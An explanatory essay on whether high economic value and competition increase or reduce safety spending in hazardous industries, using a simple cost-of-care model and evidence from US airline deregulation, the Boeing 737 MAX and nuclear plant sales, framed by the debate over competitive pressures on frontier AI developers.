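# Do competition and high economic value increase safety investment in hazardous industries?

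## How value and competition can change what a firm spends on safety

A hazardous industry is one in which ordinary work carries some risk of killing people or destroying a great deal of property. Examples include airlines, nuclear power, railroads, coal mining, oil drilling and much of manufacturing. Safety investment is the money, staff and time that firms in these industries put into making accidents rarer or less harmful. Law and workplace habits affect how much firms invest, and two economic factors may as well: how much the hazardous activity earns and how much competition the firms face.

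People now ask the same question about frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. These companies expect enormous revenue and compete closely, and some of their leaders have warned publicly that the technology could lead to catastrophe. Their industry is young, so people who argue about its incentives tend to cite evidence from older industries.

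High economic value and competition could each raise or lower a firm's spending on safety. An industry worth a great deal of money may invest in safety because it has the means and a lot to lose, but it may also skimp because every week of delay is expensive. Competition may encourage firms to be safe, since customers can leave a dangerous supplier. It may also force a firm whose rivals undercut it to save money, and maintenance and training may be easy to cut.

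### Who holds which view

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has made the optimistic case that people's freedom not to use a dangerous technology limits the harm it does. People fly only when a flight is worth more to them than the risk of dying in a crash, so on average those who fly are better off, and aeroplanes do not make the world worse. The more dangerous a technology is, the less anyone wants to build or use it, which gives everyone involved some incentive to make it safer, a problem Garfinkel regards as largely one of engineering. On this view, an unsafe technology can do great damage on balance only if its accidents mainly harm people who do not use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory. Economists call such damage external harm when nobody charges the firm for it.

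One reply to Garfinkel drew on the history of nuclear weapons. American planners weighed the risk of accidents against military readiness when they decided how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air, and several of those bombers crashed, one of them in Greenland in 1968. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want that risk reduced but could not reduce it. Garfinkel accepted the example and listed four conditions that a dangerous technology must meet to spread despite its risks: large benefits to each user, small personal risks, large risks to others, and slow progress in safety. He thought weapons of mass destruction were unusual in meeting all four. But the first two also hold for a household that buys electricity from a reactor three hundred miles away.

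Allan Dafoe has written that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours introduces him as director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. A reader objected that his claim is often false, since buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety and manufacturers advertise it. The reader did think competition would make AI less safe, but only because an unsafe AI system harms third parties.

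Dafoe answered that they were using "safety" in two senses. He was worried about whatever part of safety does not help a firm win. Where customers reward a safe car, safety is part of performance and competition will supply it. He defined competitive pressure as how steeply a competitor's chance of winning rises with what it invests in winning. The slope is flat in a lottery, and for a competitor that is hopelessly behind or comfortably ahead. It can be steep when competitors are nearly even, and then each dollar spent on something else greatly lowers the chance of winning. Dafoe held that this pressure can reduce safety even if the danger falls on the competitor alone, because people rationally accept more risk to stay in a close contest and sacrifice more for a bigger prize. So he opposes the claim about value as well as the one about competition.

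One participant brought up seat belts, which carmakers took decades to fit as standard. Another replied that when Ford sold belts as a $27 option, 2 percent of its buyers took them. On that evidence, competition gave drivers the safety they were willing to pay for, which was very little. Everyone in the exchange agreed that competition is worse for safety when outsiders bear the harm. They disagreed about competition in which no outsider gets hurt, and about how much safety customers will notice and pay for, which varies by industry.

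It is possible to be gloomy about competition and hopeful about money. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn come close to that position for AI firms in a model that the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* summarises: each firm devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter, yet when there are few firms, extra resources may improve safety. (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask a related question about rival states.)

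### Whether money buys safety at all

Both optimistic claims assume that safety spending works, which sociologists have debated since the 1980s. Perrow (1999) argues in *Normal Accidents* that complexity and tight coupling together make a major accident more probable over time, whatever steps people take to increase safety. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that operators do not foresee, and in a tightly coupled one, there is no slack between one failure and the next. On this view, extra safety spending may achieve less than expected, because every added alarm or backup pump is another part that can interact with the rest.

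Researchers on what they called high-reliability organisations disagreed. They had watched crews on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control do dangerous work for long periods with very few accidents. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Scott Sagan's summary of their belief that well-designed and well-managed organisations can make up for known human frailties and behave more rationally than individuals do. But a navy does not compete with cheaper rivals for customers, so even a reader who finds the research convincing cannot infer from it that a firm under price pressure would keep paying for spare crew and constant drills.

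The two schools come closest to the economic question when they discuss production pressure. The safety researchers Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung described how competitive pressure to cut costs makes organisations drift towards accidents through many small decisions, each of which looks reasonable to the person making it. This happens partly because an extra hour of output earns money today, while an hour of maintenance only prevents a failure at some unknown later date.

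Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. John Carroll and his co-authors add that the normal-accident and high-reliability schools did not engage with each other's arguments, partly because they did not separate reliability from safety. A plant that never stops is reliable, but it may be unsafe if it keeps running only because nobody dares to shut it down.

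### A model of the spending decision

A small model makes it easier to see what value and competition each do. Suppose a firm spends x million dollars on safety. With no spending the probability of an accident is p0, and each further million removes a fixed fraction of whatever risk is left, at a rate k, so that the probability becomes p0·exp(−kx). If the accident happens, the firm bears a loss L. That covers everything the accident costs the firm itself, including damages, the wrecked plant and the profits it would have earned had customers still trusted it. The firm chooses x to make this sum as small as possible:

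x + p0·exp(−kx)·L

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, works with the general form of the expression, the cost of care plus the expected loss. The firm should go on spending until one more dollar of safety saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which happens when k·p0·L·exp(−kx) = 1. Solving for x gives

x* = ln(k·p0·L)/k

In this example, p0 and k are both 0.1, so a firm that spends nothing on safety has a one-in-ten chance of an accident, and each million spent removes roughly a tenth of the remaining risk. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any industry.

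| Case | Loss the firm counts | Safety spending | Accident probability left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller stake | $1 billion | $23 million | 1% |
| Larger stake | $10 billion | $46 million | 0.1% |
| Full harm, outsiders included | $100 billion | $69 million | 0.01% |
| Rivals have halved the larger stake | $5 billion | $39 million | 0.2% |
| Larger stake, each safety dollar costs two | $10 billion | $39 million | 0.2% |

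A tenfold increase in the stake doubles spending here and cuts the risk to a tenth, which gives some support to the claim about value. But spending falls from 2.3% to 0.46% of the stake, because each tenfold increase in L adds the same $23 million. A valuable industry can therefore spend more on safety than a poor one while spending a much smaller share of its money on it.

External harm creates a different problem, because a firm has less reason to prevent losses that others bear. Suppose an accident would cost the world $100 billion, of which the firm would bear $10 billion. The firm stops spending on safety at $46 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster and an expected harm of $100 million. Another $23 million would reduce the expected harm by $90 million, to $10 million. The firm doesn't spend it because its own expected loss would fall by only $9 million.

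Competition can reduce safety spending in at least two ways. If rivals have cut the firm's future profits, it has less to lose, and halving L lowers spending from $46 million to $39 million. Rivals can also make safety more expensive. If safety work delays the product, and each dollar spent on it costs another dollar in lost sales, spending again falls to $39 million and the accident probability again doubles. In the delay case, however, the firm gives up $78 million including lost sales, so its managers can truthfully say that safety costs them more than before, even though the plant is more dangerous.

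A product's value also affects safety spending in two ways. If c is the full cost of a dollar's worth of safety work, including delay, the solution becomes x* = ln(k·p0·L/c)/k. A more valuable product raises L, the loss from an accident, because the firm has more to lose. It also raises c, because each week of delay forgoes more revenue. If both rise tenfold, spending does not change. So the claim that valuable industries fund their own safety depends on L growing proportionally faster than c, and there is no general reason why it should.

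The formula does not include profit itself, so a rich firm and a poor one with the same L choose the same x. The argument that a profitable firm can afford safety therefore depends on a further assumption, such as a lender refusing to finance repairs at the poor firm.

In theory, competition may also make no difference to safety. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, describe the traditional result that a monopolist and a competitive industry choose the same, efficient level of safety. Either customers subtract the expected harm from the price they will pay, or the law makes the firm compensate them. In both cases the firm gains by minimising production cost plus expected harm per unit. Competition changes the number of units, which does not affect the level of safety that minimises this sum.

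The result holds only if the victims are customers, customers can see how safe the product is, unit costs are constant, and harm grows in proportion to the quantity sold. If customers cannot observe safety and the firm is not liable to them, it spends nothing on safety, and sensible customers expect this. If harm grows faster than quantity, as it may with some drugs and pollutants, the best level of safety rises with output, so anything that changes output also changes safety.

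Other models predict a direction for the effect, but not always the same one. Hausken (2012), in *Production versus safety in a risky competitive industry*, models two firms that divide their resources between production and safety and then compete on price. Whether the firms invest more or less in safety when their products are closer substitutes depends on the shape of the curve relating safety spending to risk. Either way, firms that each maximise their own profit invest less in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit, and less than a planner would want.

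### Reputation needs a margin

A large part of L is reputation, which is worth protecting only if it earns the firm something. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models this for goods whose quality buyers cannot check before paying. It assumes that once a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never again trusts it with anything they cannot inspect. Even with this punishment, firms always cheat if price equals the average cost of honest production, as it does under perfect competition with no sunk investment. Honest production then brings in no surplus, so a cheating firm loses nothing when its customers leave, and it keeps what it saved by cheating.

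A margin of price over cost keeps such a firm honest, because the firm will lose that margin if it cheats. Suppose the margin is worth $1 million a year. At 5 percent interest, earning that every year indefinitely is worth $20 million today, so the firm will not skimp to save $15 million once. If competition cuts the margin to $500,000 a year, the future earnings are worth only $10 million, and the firm will skimp. Equipment that has no resale value outside the business can partly serve the same purpose, because the owner loses it along with the customers. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, likewise finds that high quality has to sell above its cost, or sellers will cut quality and take the gains before buyers notice. The premium also repays sellers for having built their reputation.

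Whether competition makes firms more careful depends on what "more competition" means. *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2017) distinguishes two forms. When rival products become closer substitutes, prices fall, so a firm gains less from keeping its reputation (Chen and Hua, 2015, the working-paper version). An increase in the number of competitors also lowers the value of a reputation, but it changes how much a firm saves by cutting back on safety as well, so safety investment can rise or fall. A study that counts firms and a study that measures how easily customers switch may therefore reach different results without either being wrong.

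One problem with applying these theories to rare disasters is that customers can't easily tell when a firm has let safety slip. Diners can judge a kitchen by the end of a meal, but passengers learn almost nothing about an airline's maintenance from landing safely, because badly maintained aircraft also nearly always land. In the worked example, halving the stake doubles the accident probability from 0.1% to 0.2%. If those are yearly figures, a firm could skimp for decades before anything revealed it. Customers also have to know which firm to blame. Klein and Leffler point out that when buyers cannot tell producers apart, the penalty for one firm's bad quality falls on the whole industry, so each firm again bears only part of the damage it does.

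### Short horizons and firms that cannot pay

The $20 million in the example is for a firm that expects to operate forever. If the firm has two years left, a margin of $1 million a year is worth less than $2 million, and almost any saving on safety is worth more. *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price* (Panzar and Savage, 2011) reviews work in which established firms receive random "death notices", warnings that they will close after a certain number of periods, and those with little time left are tempted to cheat. In another group of models, incompetent owners buy a business for its good name and run it down while customers are still unaware of the sale.

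In Panzar and Savage's version, production costs fluctuate. Firms first pay for the equipment and training that high quality requires. Each firm then learns its production costs for the period and privately decides whether to deliver the quality its reputation promises, deliver something worse, or shut down. Firms with moderately high costs cheat, and customers know roughly how many do, but not which ones. Cheating when costs are high fits the common intuition that quality slips in bad times. However, Panzar and Savage note that if demand fluctuated instead, firms would do best to cheat when demand was highest, because they would have the most units to cheat on. They find this counterintuitive and leave it aside, but it deserves more attention for hazardous industries in a boom.

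A firm near bankruptcy also has less reason to spend on safety, because a court cannot collect more than the firm has. Shavell calls a party judgment-proof when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that may build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then invest too little in its safety. With the invented numbers used earlier, capping the loss at $100 million gives k·p0·L = 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the utility would spend nothing on safety. This agrees with one of Shavell's general results, that under strict liability (where the injurer pays regardless of fault) parties with sufficiently low assets take no care.

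A cap on losses also makes taking risks more attractive. Suppose the utility can save $20 million by dropping a safety programme, but doing so raises the risk of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected harm is $100 million. The utility can lose only its $100 million in assets, so its own expected loss is $1 million. It gains $19 million on average, while society as a whole, including the utility, loses $80 million. A bigger firm has more assets for a court to take, so in this respect value does help safety, at least until the possible harm outgrows those assets.

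Shavell shows why firms that could not pay for all the harm they might cause may not want liability insurance. A firm with $30,000 in assets that buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses it would never have had to pay. If it buys insurance anyway, the effect on care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can check whether a valve is installed and price the policy accordingly. Judging how well a utility trains its operators is much harder, and the utility has less reason to train them well once someone else pays for accidents.

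Governments can require firms to hold assets or insurance before they operate, and bonds for oil and gas wells follow the same reasoning. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules may improve decisions but may also exclude some small operators who ought to be in the business. Firms with few assets can also spend too much on precaution. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes conditions under which this happens, but only where precaution makes accidents less likely, not where it only makes them less severe. One possible reason is that victims can no longer collect the money a firm has already spent on precaution.

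### Spending, share and outcomes

Researchers testing these effects have to choose whether to measure safety investment, the safety share or safety outcomes, which do not always move together. The safety share is safety investment divided by the firm's total spending. It can fall while safety investment rises, as it did for the firm with the larger stake. Safety outcomes, such as accidents, injuries or rule violations, can worsen when safety investment rises or improve when it falls.

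In the model, safety spending can rise without reducing risk, and it can fall while risk also falls. The firm in the example spends $46 million and runs a 0.1% risk. If its process becomes twice as dangerous, so that p0 is 0.2, it spends $53 million and ends up with the same 0.1% risk. The extra $7 million only offsets the added danger. If instead each safety dollar works twice as well, so that k is 0.2, spending drops to about $26 million and the risk halves. If competition forces managers to find better methods, it could have this effect, and someone who studied only budgets would mistake the improvement for cutting corners. The number of accidents also depends on the amount of activity. An industry that halves the risk per flight but flies three times as much has more crashes.

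Safety in most industries changes over time for many reasons, so comparing the years before and after a market opened proves little about whether competition caused the change. Much of this research therefore uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar group that was not affected. For example, a government might open an industry to competition in the north of a country but not in the south. If injuries per hundred workers then fell from 5.0 to 4.0 at northern plants and from 5.5 to 5.0 at southern plants, 0.5 of the northern fall would presumably have happened without competition. The estimated effect of competition is the rest of the northern fall, or 0.5 fewer injuries per hundred workers.

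The method assumes that without the reform the north would have followed the same trend as the south. Researchers usually check whether the two regions moved in parallel beforehand, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. The assumption fails if the government picked the north because its plants were already improving, or if owners saw the reform coming and cut maintenance a year early. It also fails if firms responded by moving their most dangerous work south. If the study measures injuries that firms report themselves, a fall may mean that supervisors have begun to discourage reports. A reform that lets in rivals also tends to change prices, profits and owners at the same time, so the estimate measures the combined effect and cannot by itself show which change was responsible.

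Catastrophes are even harder to study because they are so rare. If a hundred firms each have a 0.1% yearly risk of a catastrophe and competition doubles that risk, the industry goes from an average of one catastrophe per decade to two. No statistical method could reliably tell that difference from chance. Researchers therefore tend to count more common events, such as minor injuries, violations and unplanned shutdowns, and then have to argue that these rise and fall with catastrophes.

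## Airlines and aircraft makers after US deregulation

US airlines offer an unusually good test of whether competition and profit affect safety. Even privately held airlines have to disclose their financial results, and the National Transportation Safety Board logs their accidents, including minor ones such as a baggage cart hitting a plane. Congress also changed the amount of competition abruptly. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which routes each airline could fly and what it could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of that year phased out those powers, which let airlines set their own fares and routes and made it much easier for new firms to enter. The Act left safety with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which kept its rules on maintenance, equipment and training and continued to inspect carriers.

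Deregulation did not allow airlines to fall below the federal safety standard. But an airline that exceeds the standard, for example by buying newer aircraft or hiring more experienced pilots, can stop doing so when money is short. An airline can also break a rule and hope that no inspector notices. Much of the research on whether airlines did these things comes from Nancy Rose, an economist then at MIT. In *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (1987), Rose quotes a critic, Thayer, who thought deregulation would force firms to "cheat and cut corners". She also names several groups with reasons to resist such behavior. Insurers can raise a careless airline's premiums, passengers can stop flying with it, and pilots and flight attendants have the most to fear from bad maintenance because they fly the most.

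### Accident rates before and after 1978

Flying became safer after US deregulation. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the economic research, reports that large US carriers had 54 percent fewer accidents per million flights in the ten years after deregulation than in the ten years before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86.

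Flying had been getting safer for decades, though. In a 1987 paper, Rose put the decline in the accident rate at 6.4 percent a year between 1955 and 1986, and attributed most of it to technology such as radar, jet engines and better flight simulators. At that pace the rate falls by about 47 percent every ten years, so the old trend accounts for most of the 54 percent decline. Rose tested for a departure from the trend after 1978 and found no clear change. In the last four years of the 1991 review's data, 1987 to 1990, accident rates were slightly above the trend.

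The trend cannot show the effect of competition, because every large US carrier was deregulated at once, leaving none under the old rules for comparison. Other things also changed at about the same time. The FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, and in 1981 the government lost many of its air traffic controllers in a strike.

The causes of accidents provide limited evidence that airlines did not respond to competition by neglecting maintenance, which should have led to more accidents that began with equipment failure. According to Rose's review, Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn found that such accidents fell by 71 percent, more than accidents as a whole. The review also describes a 1990 draft by Mark Kennet, who examined the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation, the airlines left engines in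 service for longer between maintenance shop visits, yet the engines were no more likely to shut down. This suggests that some of the earlier visits had done little good, although 42 engines are too few to rule out a small increase in rare failures.

Deregulation also affected safety by changing how people travelled. Jet airlines dropped some small towns, and commuter airlines took over the routes. Commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings in 1979–85, compared with 0.38 for the largest established jet airlines. But the commuter airlines that replaced jets were mostly the larger ones, which had 0.67 deaths per million boardings, and their flights made fewer stops than the jets had. The risk per trip was 0.87 deaths per million on the large commuter airlines and 0.60 on the jets. The new service was also more frequent, so some people flew instead of driving. Driving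 the same routes carried a risk of between 1.9 and 2.3 deaths per million trips.

One study estimated that lower fares after deregulation prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year nationwide by moving drivers onto planes. Rose considers this implausibly high, because it would mean that former drivers accounted for most of the growth in air travel. Still, a fifth of that effect would save more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of passengers who died on US airlines in any year of the 1980s. Price competition may therefore have saved more lives by lowering fares than airlines could have saved by spending more on safety, but airline accident rates don't include the road deaths it prevented.

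People worried most about new airlines. Arnold Barnett and Mary Higgins found that passengers on 19 jet airlines founded or expanded after 1978 had a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying on each flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines. However, only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash. In studies that counted all accidents instead of deaths, new airlines did no worse than established ones, and in one study they had fewer than half as many accidents, other things equal. Savage writes in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines that entered in the early 1990s did have worse records than established ones, which he suspects was due more to inexperience than to greed.

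Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), however, find in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety* that accidents per departure increased after 1978. Their data run to 2002 and include regional airlines, so the finding may reflect the 1990s or a different mix of carriers. Even so, the continued improvement Rose found up to 1990 can't be treated as settled for the whole period.

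### Do profitable airlines have fewer accidents?

Comparing airlines with each other avoids some of these problems, because airlines operating in the same year share the same technology and regulation. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared 35 large scheduled passenger carriers between 1957 and 1986. Rose measured profit by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and taxes.

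The study relates each year's accidents to the previous year's margin. Crashes cost money, so if Rose had used the same year's margin, she might have mistaken a result of accidents for their cause. The lag also gives a cut in training or maintenance time to do harm. The model assumes that accidents happen at random, with an expected number of

departures × exp(b × last year's margin + other terms)

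The other terms cover the length of flights, the airline's accumulated experience, its share of international flights, whether it was an Alaskan carrier, and the year. Rose estimated b at −0.969 (standard error 0.537), which is significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a carrier with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

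The effect is too small for an airline to notice. For an airline with 75,000 departures a year, the improvement would prevent one accident about every 53 years.

When Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, the relationship between low profit and accidents became stronger. This comparison removes constant differences between airlines, such as consistently better management, which could both raise profits and prevent accidents. The result makes it more likely that low profit leads to accidents, though an airline whose management deteriorated partway through the period could produce the same pattern.

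The relationship was strongest among the 15 smallest carriers in the sample, which included Air Florida, Midway and the Alaskan and Hawaiian airlines. It was weaker among the 14 medium-sized carriers, and Rose found no clear effect at the six largest, such as American, Delta and United. Accidents are so rare that these differences could be due to chance, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident. In data from 26 carriers between 1981 and 1986, the relationship between margin and incidents differed clearly by carrier size. Each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at small carriers and 2 to 3 percent fewer at medium-sized carriers.

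Among the largest carriers, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. Airlines report many incidents themselves, so the more profitable large carriers may be less safe, or they may report more candidly. Rose argues that self-reporting probably does not undermine her finding for smaller airlines. If struggling airlines hide incidents, they will look safer than they are, which would conceal the relationship she found between low profits and more incidents.

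Profit might matter only to smaller airlines because a large airline may find it easier to borrow in a bad year, so it can pay for maintenance when profits fall. A large airline's accident record is also more informative because the airline flies so much, and the FAA may watch large airlines more closely. Raghavan and Rhoades studied 12 major and 18 regional airlines after deregulation. Savage describes their results as remarkably similar to Rose's, with a statistically significant relationship between profit and safety at the regional airlines but not at the majors.

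Rose says the 1990 study is not an argument for or against deregulation. Applying the study's results to competition would require knowing how far deregulation reduced margins and whether regulated airlines had been providing too much safety or too little.

### Profit across the whole industry

Rose's 1987 paper found no increase in accidents after years when the industry's average margin was low, although one might expect an increase if low profit makes airlines less safe. Lower margins went with slightly fewer accidents the following year, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

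This is less of a contradiction than it seems. The test has fewer than thirty yearly observations, and the industry's accident rate depends heavily on the biggest airlines, which make the most flights and whose safety appears not to depend on profit. A year of low profits could make several small carriers more dangerous without visibly changing the industry's accident rate.

Monthly data give a more powerful test. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) analysed 1,628 US airline accidents and serious incidents between 1990 and 2014. These events became more common about three months after fuel prices or interest rates rose. A 10 percent rise in fuel prices was associated with 8 to 9 percent more events, or roughly one extra every two months across the industry. However, the fuel result is fragile because it is statistically significant only with a lag of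 exactly three months.

Stamolampros also measured competition directly, using an index of how much a few airlines dominate the domestic market. Accidents were less common when the market became more concentrated. This supports the view that competition makes flying less safe, but the evidence is weak because the result is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Stamolampros compared two explanations for why economic conditions mattered: managers cutting back, and stressed employees making mistakes. He measured the first by airlines' violations of workplace safety rules and the second by employees' online reviews. Only the violations predicted accidents. This suggests that managers cutting back was the reason, but workplace safety violations are a rather indirect measure of decisions about aircraft maintenance.

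### Airlines close to their targets

Peter Madsen, a management researcher at Brigham Young University, studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, accidents were most likely at airlines very close to their financial targets and became less likely as results moved away from the target in either direction. Each 10 percent deviation went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. The pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents. The studies above all look instead for risk that rises or falls steadily with profit.

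Madsen's work draws on the behavioural theory of the firm, in which managers judge their results against a goal (*BYU Study Finds Link Between Airline Profitability and Risk*, The Daily Universe, 2012). A manager who is slightly short of the goal can reach it by postponing some maintenance, and one who is slightly ahead may fear slipping below it. Postponing maintenance makes little difference to a manager who is far below or far above the goal. Madsen doubts that anyone consciously decides to trade safety for the goal, but thinks people take risks to reach goals without realising it.

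Madsen's finding is hard to square with the view that richer airlines are safer. If an airline aims for a profit margin of 5 percent, on Madsen's account it becomes more dangerous as it recovers from a loss to 5 percent, and safer again as its margin rises from 5 percent to 15. A study that fits one straight line across both ranges will find that profit improves safety, worsens it or has no effect, depending on which airlines are in the sample. Madsen thinks this is why earlier studies disagreed. The result also fits poorly with the theory that firms near bankruptcy take the most risk, because Madsen's airlines were relatively safe when they were doing much worse than usual.

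Whether an airline is "doing badly" depends on the measure, because it can miss this year's target and still have plenty of assets, or meet it while deep in debt. *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety* (Dionne, Gagné and colleagues, 1997) examined debt as well as profit at 120 Canadian airlines between 1976 and 1987, before Canada deregulated. Savage reports that profit made no significant difference at the large airlines. Among the small ones, those with higher margins had more accidents, the opposite of what Rose found.

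The results for debt and maintenance may explain this. Small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents. Maintenance is an operating expense, so an airline that skimps on it will report a higher margin and may then have more accidents. Moderate debt did not worsen safety, and among small airlines with positive equity, those with more debt relative to equity were safer. Airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse safety records. That fits the theory of the judgment-proof firm, which has few assets of its own to lose if it causes an accident.

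Maintenance spending is not a reliable measure of safety either. In a 1987 paper, Rose divided US carriers into high and low spenders on maintenance per mile flown, and found that the low spenders' accident rate was only half to two-thirds that of the high spenders. Rose suspects that international airlines, which spent heavily and flew riskier routes, account for part of the difference. Old aircraft might also contribute, since they need more repairs and break down more often.

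### Do passengers and investors punish crashes?

Competition can make airlines safer only if an unsafe one loses business. According to Rose's review, Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that an airline's shares fell by about 1.3 percent, or roughly $12 million in 1990 dollars, on the first trading day after a fatal crash with passengers on board. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that shares fell by about 2.3 percent over two days after crashes caused by pilot error, and that higher insurance premiums explained a third to a half of the loss. The fall was about half as large when the carrier was not at fault, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that investors treated the two kinds of crash differently.

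Before deregulation, crashes had almost no effect on demand for the airline involved. After deregulation, an airline that had a crash lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, although the estimate comes from only 13 crashes. Savage notes that the loss was larger in Taiwan, at about 22 percent a month for two and a half months. Rival airlines there also lost about 5 percent of their passengers. When a crash frightens people away from flying altogether, competitors gain little from having been more careful.

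Aircraft makers have sometimes lost more than airlines after a crash. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people. Shares of its maker, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10 percent in four days and by another 10 percent when the FAA grounded all DC-10s. Yet a study of 18 routes found that passengers did not systematically avoid the aircraft in the following six months. When another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about a third of the passengers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks. Most had returned within eight weeks, and the maker's shares moved with the rest of the market. Rose therefore thinks that investors in 1979 may have been reacting more to the regulator than to any loss of reputation.

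Reputation may still discourage carelessness even if the penalties after a crash are small. Passengers already know that planes occasionally crash, so they may learn little from one crash about whether an airline has become careless. Rose points out that a market in which the threat of ruin keeps every airline careful would look much like one in which passengers ignore safety, because people would hardly react to a typical crash in either.

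Most large American airlines have statistically indistinguishable safety records, and hardly any airlines compete on safety, although in theory they should. In Savage's model, two equally safe airlines cut their fares until neither makes a profit. If one becomes safer and charges more, while the other serves people who care mainly about price, both can earn money.

Savage's main explanation is that passengers cannot see differences in safety between airlines. They can compare seats and schedules, but even safety professionals struggle to estimate an airline's chance of a crash. An airline that invested in extra safety would have trouble persuading anyone to pay for it, and advertising its crash rate would remind customers that planes crash. Federal rules also prevent airlines from selling cheap, dangerous flights. Savage also cites John Nance's argument that maintenance executives struggle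 to resist budget cuts after deregulation because they cannot say how much risk a particular cut adds.

Savage observes that airlines provide more than the bare minimum of safety that this logic implies. He suggests that passengers can at least recognise a notoriously bad airline, and that people dread air crashes enough to demand very high safety from the whole industry. So the market may discourage an airline from becoming conspicuously dangerous while giving it little reason to be safer than its rivals.

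### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers sell to airlines, which understand aircraft far better than passengers do, so competition should reward safety here if it does anywhere. But airlines also care about fuel and training costs, and meeting those preferences made the 737 MAX more dangerous.

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet with more efficient engines. The next summer American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but within weeks it committed to putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines changed how the plane, called the 737 MAX, handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings triggered it on two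 flights, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present the flight-control software MCAS as a minor change. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as catastrophic.

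Lack of money cannot explain these decisions, since Boeing earned about $10 billion in 2018. Boeing and Airbus were nearly alone in the market and closely matched, and Dafoe expects pressure to be greatest under those conditions. In terms of the earlier model, the rivalry raised the cost of each dollar of safety work. Boeing took the risk even though the possible loss was enormous. The grounding that followed the crashes cost the company roughly $20 billion.

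How much of this resulted from competition with Airbus is uncertain. The committee's staff also criticised Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, its concealment of information, and the FAA's practice of delegating much of its certification work to Boeing employees. Without rivals, Boeing might have made some of the same mistakes, though it would have had less reason to hurry.

### Artificial intelligence in aviation

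Will Hunt's *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), published by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, examines whether competition was leading aviation firms to adopt unsafe AI. Hunt interviewed people in and around the industry and found little sign of a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts back on safety because its rivals do or might. If anything, he saw a long, slow race to the top. Companies were experimenting with AI but were reluctant to let it control anything that could bring down an aircraft.

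Regulation probably explains much of this caution. Aviation authorities expect a developer to show in advance that flight software will do what its specification requires, which is difficult for a system that learns its behaviour from data. A company would gain little by rushing such a system, because it could not sell it until the authorities approved it. Hunt's interviews are therefore better evidence about competition among firms that need permission to launch than among firms that do not.

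## Nuclear reactors sold into competitive electricity markets

Nuclear power offers a better test of competition than airlines, because some reactors stayed under the old rules. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, count 103 commercial reactors in the United States, all owned by electric utilities at the end of 1998. Between 1999 and 2007, the utilities sold 48 of them to companies that had to sell their power at market prices. The other 55 stayed with utilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal nuclear safety regulator, continued to oversee both groups.

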